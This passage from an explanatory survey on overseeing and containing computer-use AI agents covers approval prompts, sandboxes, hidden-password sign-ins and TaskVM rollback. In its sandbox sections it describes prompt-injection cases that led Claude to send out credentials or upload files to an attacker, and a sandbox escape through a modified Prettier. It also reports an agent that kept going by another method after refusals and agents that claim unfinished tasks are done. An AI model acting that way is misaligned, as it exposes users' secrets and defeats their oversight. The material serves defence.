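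| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoices, the last display shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor, but it includes no advice on whether to refuse. Most of the improvement came from providing more information. The combined statement did better than the log by about eight percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

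A careful decision took about twice as long as a quick one, so this kind of prompt is practical only if the agent asks rarely. The prompt also made people slightly more suspicious of legitimate work. With the best display, they refused about one harmless request in seven. In ordinary use, where nearly all requests are harmless, such refusals would far outnumber the attacks people stopped. The volunteers were probably more alert than someone approving a routine purchase, because they knew to look for problems and half the requests contained one.

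More information can backfire if checking it takes too much effort. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that lets users edit its plan, approve important actions and take over the browser. Despite these controls, the people and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. In one case, a participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the cart held only two. People who had been doing something else also struggled to tell how far the agent had got, which makes taking over in the middle of a long task less useful.

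The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Li and colleagues similarly found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The most effective warnings interrupted the user and made the problem easy to check.

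Asking the user earlier may work better than asking more often. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people supervised it through a plan, but these participants were not much better at correcting it once it had started to do something wrong. For the kettle errand, this favours agreeing on the shop, the price limit and the delivery address at the start, then enforcing those limits in software.

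Such an agreement can also replace repeated approvals. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only while later actions stay within set bounds. A user could approve purchases of up to $50 from one shop, and the agent would have to ask again about a different shop or a higher price. Yan suggests narrow permissions of this kind and a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them.

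*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) uses a user's earlier choices to predict what they would allow. Those choices may not reflect what the user wants. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. A system that learned from those clicks would grant later requests based on approvals the users had not thought through.

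Refusing a request may not stop the agent from pursuing the same action another way. One of the practitioners had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another method, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If a user refuses to let the agent pay with a second card, the software also has to block other ways of using that card, or the agent may find one that doesn't trigger a prompt.

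## Isolated machines, protected passwords and recovery from errors

An agent can't pay with a second card if it can't access the card's details. The same applies to files, passwords and network connections. Limits on the agent's environment hold whatever the model outputs, even if the user doesn't notice a bad request.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which only such a limit would have helped. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had supplied the instructions, a checker that compares actions with the user's request would not have flagged the theft. Blocking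 the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach would have stopped it.

### A separate machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, files and programs. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the real computer, so an agent inside can open only the files somebody put there or shared with it. By default, Google runs Gemini's browsing and code in microVMs, small virtual machines on its own servers. Claude Duet's browser also has a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud, according to Help Net Security.

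Duet works in a cloud browser, which protects the user's own computer well. If a malicious page hijacks Duet, the agent can't delete files on the user's laptop. But the page's text still reaches the model, and the browser still has an internet connection and any logins the user has given it.

The drawback is that the machine also lacks the user's files and programs. Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer and could access only its own settings and a folder the user had chosen. The user could make the folder read-only, or let the agent write but not delete. An agent that can write can presumably still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them. Until the user connected other apps, a hijacked Cowork could damage little beyond that folder.

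Under this design, Cowork stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer them only logs to read afterwards.

Cowork now runs each session in a new temporary environment on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic keeps the local design for existing desktop installations, but on its Pro and Max plans this covers only tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026.

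### Limits on the user's own computer

OpenAI decided against running Codex in Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, because Codex needs the user's actual project and tools and because home editions of Windows don't include the feature (Wiesen, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*). Instead, the operating system starts each of Codex's commands with reduced permissions, and any program that the command starts inherits them.

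OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the default rules for a project that uses Git, a program that records changes to code:

| | Default rule | Reason | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Allowed in the project folder, except in protected places such as `.git` and `.codex` | Codex can edit code without asking, but can't change its own settings or add scripts that Git runs automatically | Codex can still damage the project |
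| Reading | Allowed almost anywhere the user can read | Programming tools need files from all over the disk | Files containing secret keys may be readable |
| Network | Off | Commands can't upload what they have read | Commands can't download the packages they need |

Letting Codex read so broadly is tolerable mainly because the network is off. If a user turns on the network so that Codex can download a package, a command may also be able to send out a secret key. For its own staff, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

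Even under the default rules, an agent's file changes can cause harm outside the sandbox later. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a tool that formats code. Codex could add malicious code to the copy of Prettier in the project folder, where it is allowed to write. Git often ignores that part of the folder, so the change might not appear in the user's list of edits. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save runs the malicious code outside the sandbox. The agent breaks no rule, because the sandbox restricts the agent's commands but not the programs that later use the files it changed.

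Claude Code had a related weakness. If a downloaded project's settings file contained a command, Claude Code ran it at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code read such files only after the user agrees.

Wiesen's first version for Windows limited network access by changing settings so that common tools sent their traffic to a dead address. A program that ignored those settings could still connect, so Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account.

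A firm limit can also permit too much. Cowork could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic now blocks requests that use any key other than the session's own. It concludes that approving an address means approving everything the agent can do there, and notes that the filter it built failed, while the standard isolation software did not.

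These limits let the software ask for permission less often. Anthropic reports that a similar sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, and OpenAI also recommends sandboxing to reduce approval fatigue.

### Why these limits fit clicks less well

Codex mainly runs commands, so its sandbox is only a partial model for computer use. Different permissions apply when Codex controls Mac apps through the screen. The user changes the Mac's settings to let Codex see and operate the screen, then approves individual apps. OpenAI says the sandbox settings still govern file access and shell commands.

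Codex's sandbox does not cover an email program that is already open, because Codex did not start it as a command. The program keeps its own network connection and full access to the mailbox, so Codex could send a file by clicking "Attach" and "Send" even though Codex's own commands are offline. If the user approves Codex's use of the file manager, a few clicks could presumably delete photographs that a sandboxed command could not touch. The user may also not be watching. Since May 2026, users have been able to send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate apps while the Mac is locked, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026).

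Anthropic's products have the same gap. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code* reported that Cowork did not run in a secured environment while controlling the screen. Anthropic usually has Claude try a direct connection to an app first, then the browser, and the screen last, mainly because using the screen is slower and more error-prone. This order also reserves the least contained method for tasks that need it.

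A virtual machine doesn't have this gap if the agent's whole desktop is inside it. OSWorld tests agents this way, so a mistaken click can damage only the test machine. But most people want an agent to use the apps and accounts they already have, and moving those into the virtual machine brings back much of the risk.

### A sign-in without showing the model the password

An agent can use an account without knowing its password. 1Password, a password manager, offers this for Claude on Macs. If the kettle shop asked the user to sign in, it would work like this:

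1. Claude asks 1Password for a login for the shop and may add a short reason. 1Password uses the request only to find matching logins.
2. The 1Password app shows the user the request, and the user approves it, chooses another login or refuses. No approval carries over to a new session.
3. The app sends the approved login to 1Password's browser extension through an encrypted channel. The extension keeps it in memory, also encrypted, for nine hours at most.
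4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches a website saved with the login, then fills in the password and submits the form.
5. If the sign-in form has gone through, the password is no longer on the page when Claude looks again. If not, the extension clears the fields first. Claude learns only whether the attempt worked.

The website check in step 4 helps because the user might not recognise a false sign-in page, while software can compare addresses exactly. 1Password also removes its usual suggestions from any tab that Claude controls, so the agent can't click one to get around the approval. The first version handles passwords and one-time codes but not passkeys or "Sign in with Google", according to Digital Trends' *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys*.

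Duet's users instead type the password into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it straight to the cloud browser. An attacker could imitate that form. Help Net Security reports that genuine requests appear only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, during a sign-in the user started. Google Password Manager can fill saved logins for Gemini on sites the user approves, on the web and on Android in the United States, without exposing the password to the model.

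After a sign-in, a site gives the browser a cookie or token that proves who the user is. Anyone who copies it may be able to use the account without the password, so hiding the password would achieve little if the agent could read the cookie or token. Help Net Security reports that Duet's agent can't read browser cookies or sign-in tokens. For connected apps, a separate service adds the token to each request after it leaves the agent's workspace.

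### What the agent can do once signed in

1Password lists Claude acting inside the signed-in session as one of its "accepted risks". In that session, the agent can do whatever the account allows, as it can after a takeover in Gemini. In the kettle errand, it could order ten kettles, change the delivery address or read old orders without seeing the password.

Hiding the password still limits the damage, because the agent can't reveal it to a stranger who might try it on the user's other accounts or use it months later. Closing the session also cuts off the agent, unless it has already changed the account. Google lets users clear the logins saved in Gemini's remote browser, which is sensible after a one-off purchase.

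Limiting the session itself requires an account with fewer permissions. Anthropic points out that companies can use an agent much more widely if it can read a database but not change it. Cowork's local virtual machine also receives a restricted token that Anthropic can cancel without signing the user out. Ordinary customers rarely have this option, because a shop's login usually allows everything from browsing to paying. They have to rely on Duet's approval rules, request limits such as ceLLMate's, or a card with a low spending limit.

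### Recording what should change and what should not

Since isolation can't prevent mistakes inside an account, the user needs a way to find and repair them. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu et al., 2026) presents TaskVM for this purpose. TaskVM is a layer of software that keeps a record of the task while an agent operates the apps. Its name is short for "task virtual machine", but it does not isolate anything.

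The record has three parts: the values the user wants, the facts that must stay the same, and what the apps currently show. Yang and colleagues give the example of postponing a project briefing by a day without disturbing a flight booking. With dates added, the record might look like this partway through:

| | Desired | Must stay the same | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing in the calendar | Wednesday | | Wednesday |
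| Date in the team announcement | Wednesday | | Tuesday |
| Flight | | Friday, 9:00 | Friday, 9:00 |

The task is complete only if

(*S*observed ⊨ *S*desired) ∧ (*S*observed ⊨ *S*preserve)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The announcement still has the old date, so this task is unfinished, even if the agent reports that it is done.

A separate verifier makes that decision from new screenshots, without access to the agent's reasoning. It looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so that something already true isn't counted as the agent's work. It also checks that the protected facts look the same as before. However, the verifier and the agent used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the tests, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two may make the same mistakes. A new date on a booking page also doesn't prove that the airline has processed the change.

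The user can pause the agent and edit the record at any time. Each edit increases a counter, and TaskVM discards any action that the agent proposed under an earlier count. If the user changes the briefing to Thursday while the agent is about to type "Wednesday", the old action never runs. TaskVM does not undo actions that have already been sent.

### What TaskVM can restore

TaskVM sorts actions into three groups by whether it can undo their effects:

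| Kind of action | Examples | What happens on rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Ticking a box in an unsubmitted form, writing a draft | TaskVM reverses the action through the app |
| Compensatable | Sending a mistaken notification | TaskVM sends a correction or cancellation |
| Irreversible | Completing a payment, deleting an account's archives | TaskVM marks the effect as permanent and offers no undo |

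An agent can correct a message it has sent, but people may have already acted on the original. If it told the whole team the wrong date, a correction may fix the plan, but somebody may already have rebooked a train. If it sent a private file to a stranger, asking them to delete it doesn't guarantee that the file will stay private.

In the kettle errand, the agent can take the kettle out of the cart with no lasting effect. Once it has placed the order, how easily the purchase can be undone depends on the shop. Cancelling within an hour might cost nothing, while returning the kettle later could mean paying for postage. Before a rollback begins, TaskVM previews which steps it can restore, so the user doesn't find out halfway through that the payment is final.

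Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents on 36 tasks in simulated apps, without an attacker. One ordinary agent acted directly and the other planned first:

| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that met every requirement | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| Average share of requirements met | 87.0% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Restored the earlier state when required | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
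| Average time per task | 554 s | 250 s | 186 s |

Three extra tasks out of 36 is a small gain for more than twice the time. The difference in recovery is larger, but it mostly confirms that a restore function helps, since the ordinary agents had none. TaskVM still failed to restore the earlier state in two of six cases. In a separate stress test, its only failure among 18 cases also involved a rollback.

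In the user study, 37 participants supervised an agent through both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. The researchers replayed recorded runs to keep the agent's behaviour the same in both, so the study couldn't test whether recovery works with a live agent. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven participants used rollback with TaskVM, and two did with chat.

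People did not intervene more successfully with TaskVM, though. By the end of the task, 18 of 35 scored interventions had worked in each condition. Yang and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that neither interface had easier opportunities to intervene. But nobody succeeded with both interfaces, when about nine people should have if the results were independent, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. On the available evidence, TaskVM made people feel more in control and trust the agent more, but there was no measured improvement in how well they corrected it.

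### Leaving the agent alone with files or accounts

Isolation is most useful when everything the agent can damage is inside the isolated machine. Suppose a user wants 5,000 photographs sorted by place and date. The user copies them into a virtual machine, turns off its network access and lets the agent work overnight. If the agent deletes half of them, the originals are safe and the user can start again with a fresh copy. The user doesn't have to approve each file operation, and even an agent that fails one time in five may be worth using.

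Anthropic makes the same argument for coding. It provides a ready-made container, a lighter kind of isolated environment, so that Claude Code can run unattended without approval for each action. The user still has to inspect the result before using it elsewhere, as the Prettier example shows. Starting each run in a new environment also helps against injected text, but only if the text is deleted with the old environment. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in the agent's memory or a shared folder can return every time the agent starts.

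The kettle errand can't stay inside such a boundary because its purpose is to change something outside it. The order and payment are on the shop's servers, so deleting the virtual machine does not cancel them.

Restoring a machine can cause a new mistake. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tools for building agents can recover from a lost container by continuing from the last saved checkpoint. If that checkpoint was saved just before the agent ordered a kettle, the restored agent may have no record of the purchase and buy a second one. To avoid this, it would have to check the shop's order history before trying again.

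Many online tasks can be divided so that only a small part needs this care. An agent could spend the night comparing kettles in an isolated browser that isn't signed in anywhere, and leave a recommendation for the morning. The user, or a second session with a spending limit, would then sign in and place the order. Other tasks can't be divided this way. If an agent answers customers' emails all night, every message affects someone else, and running the agent in a virtual machine doesn't make those messages reversible.
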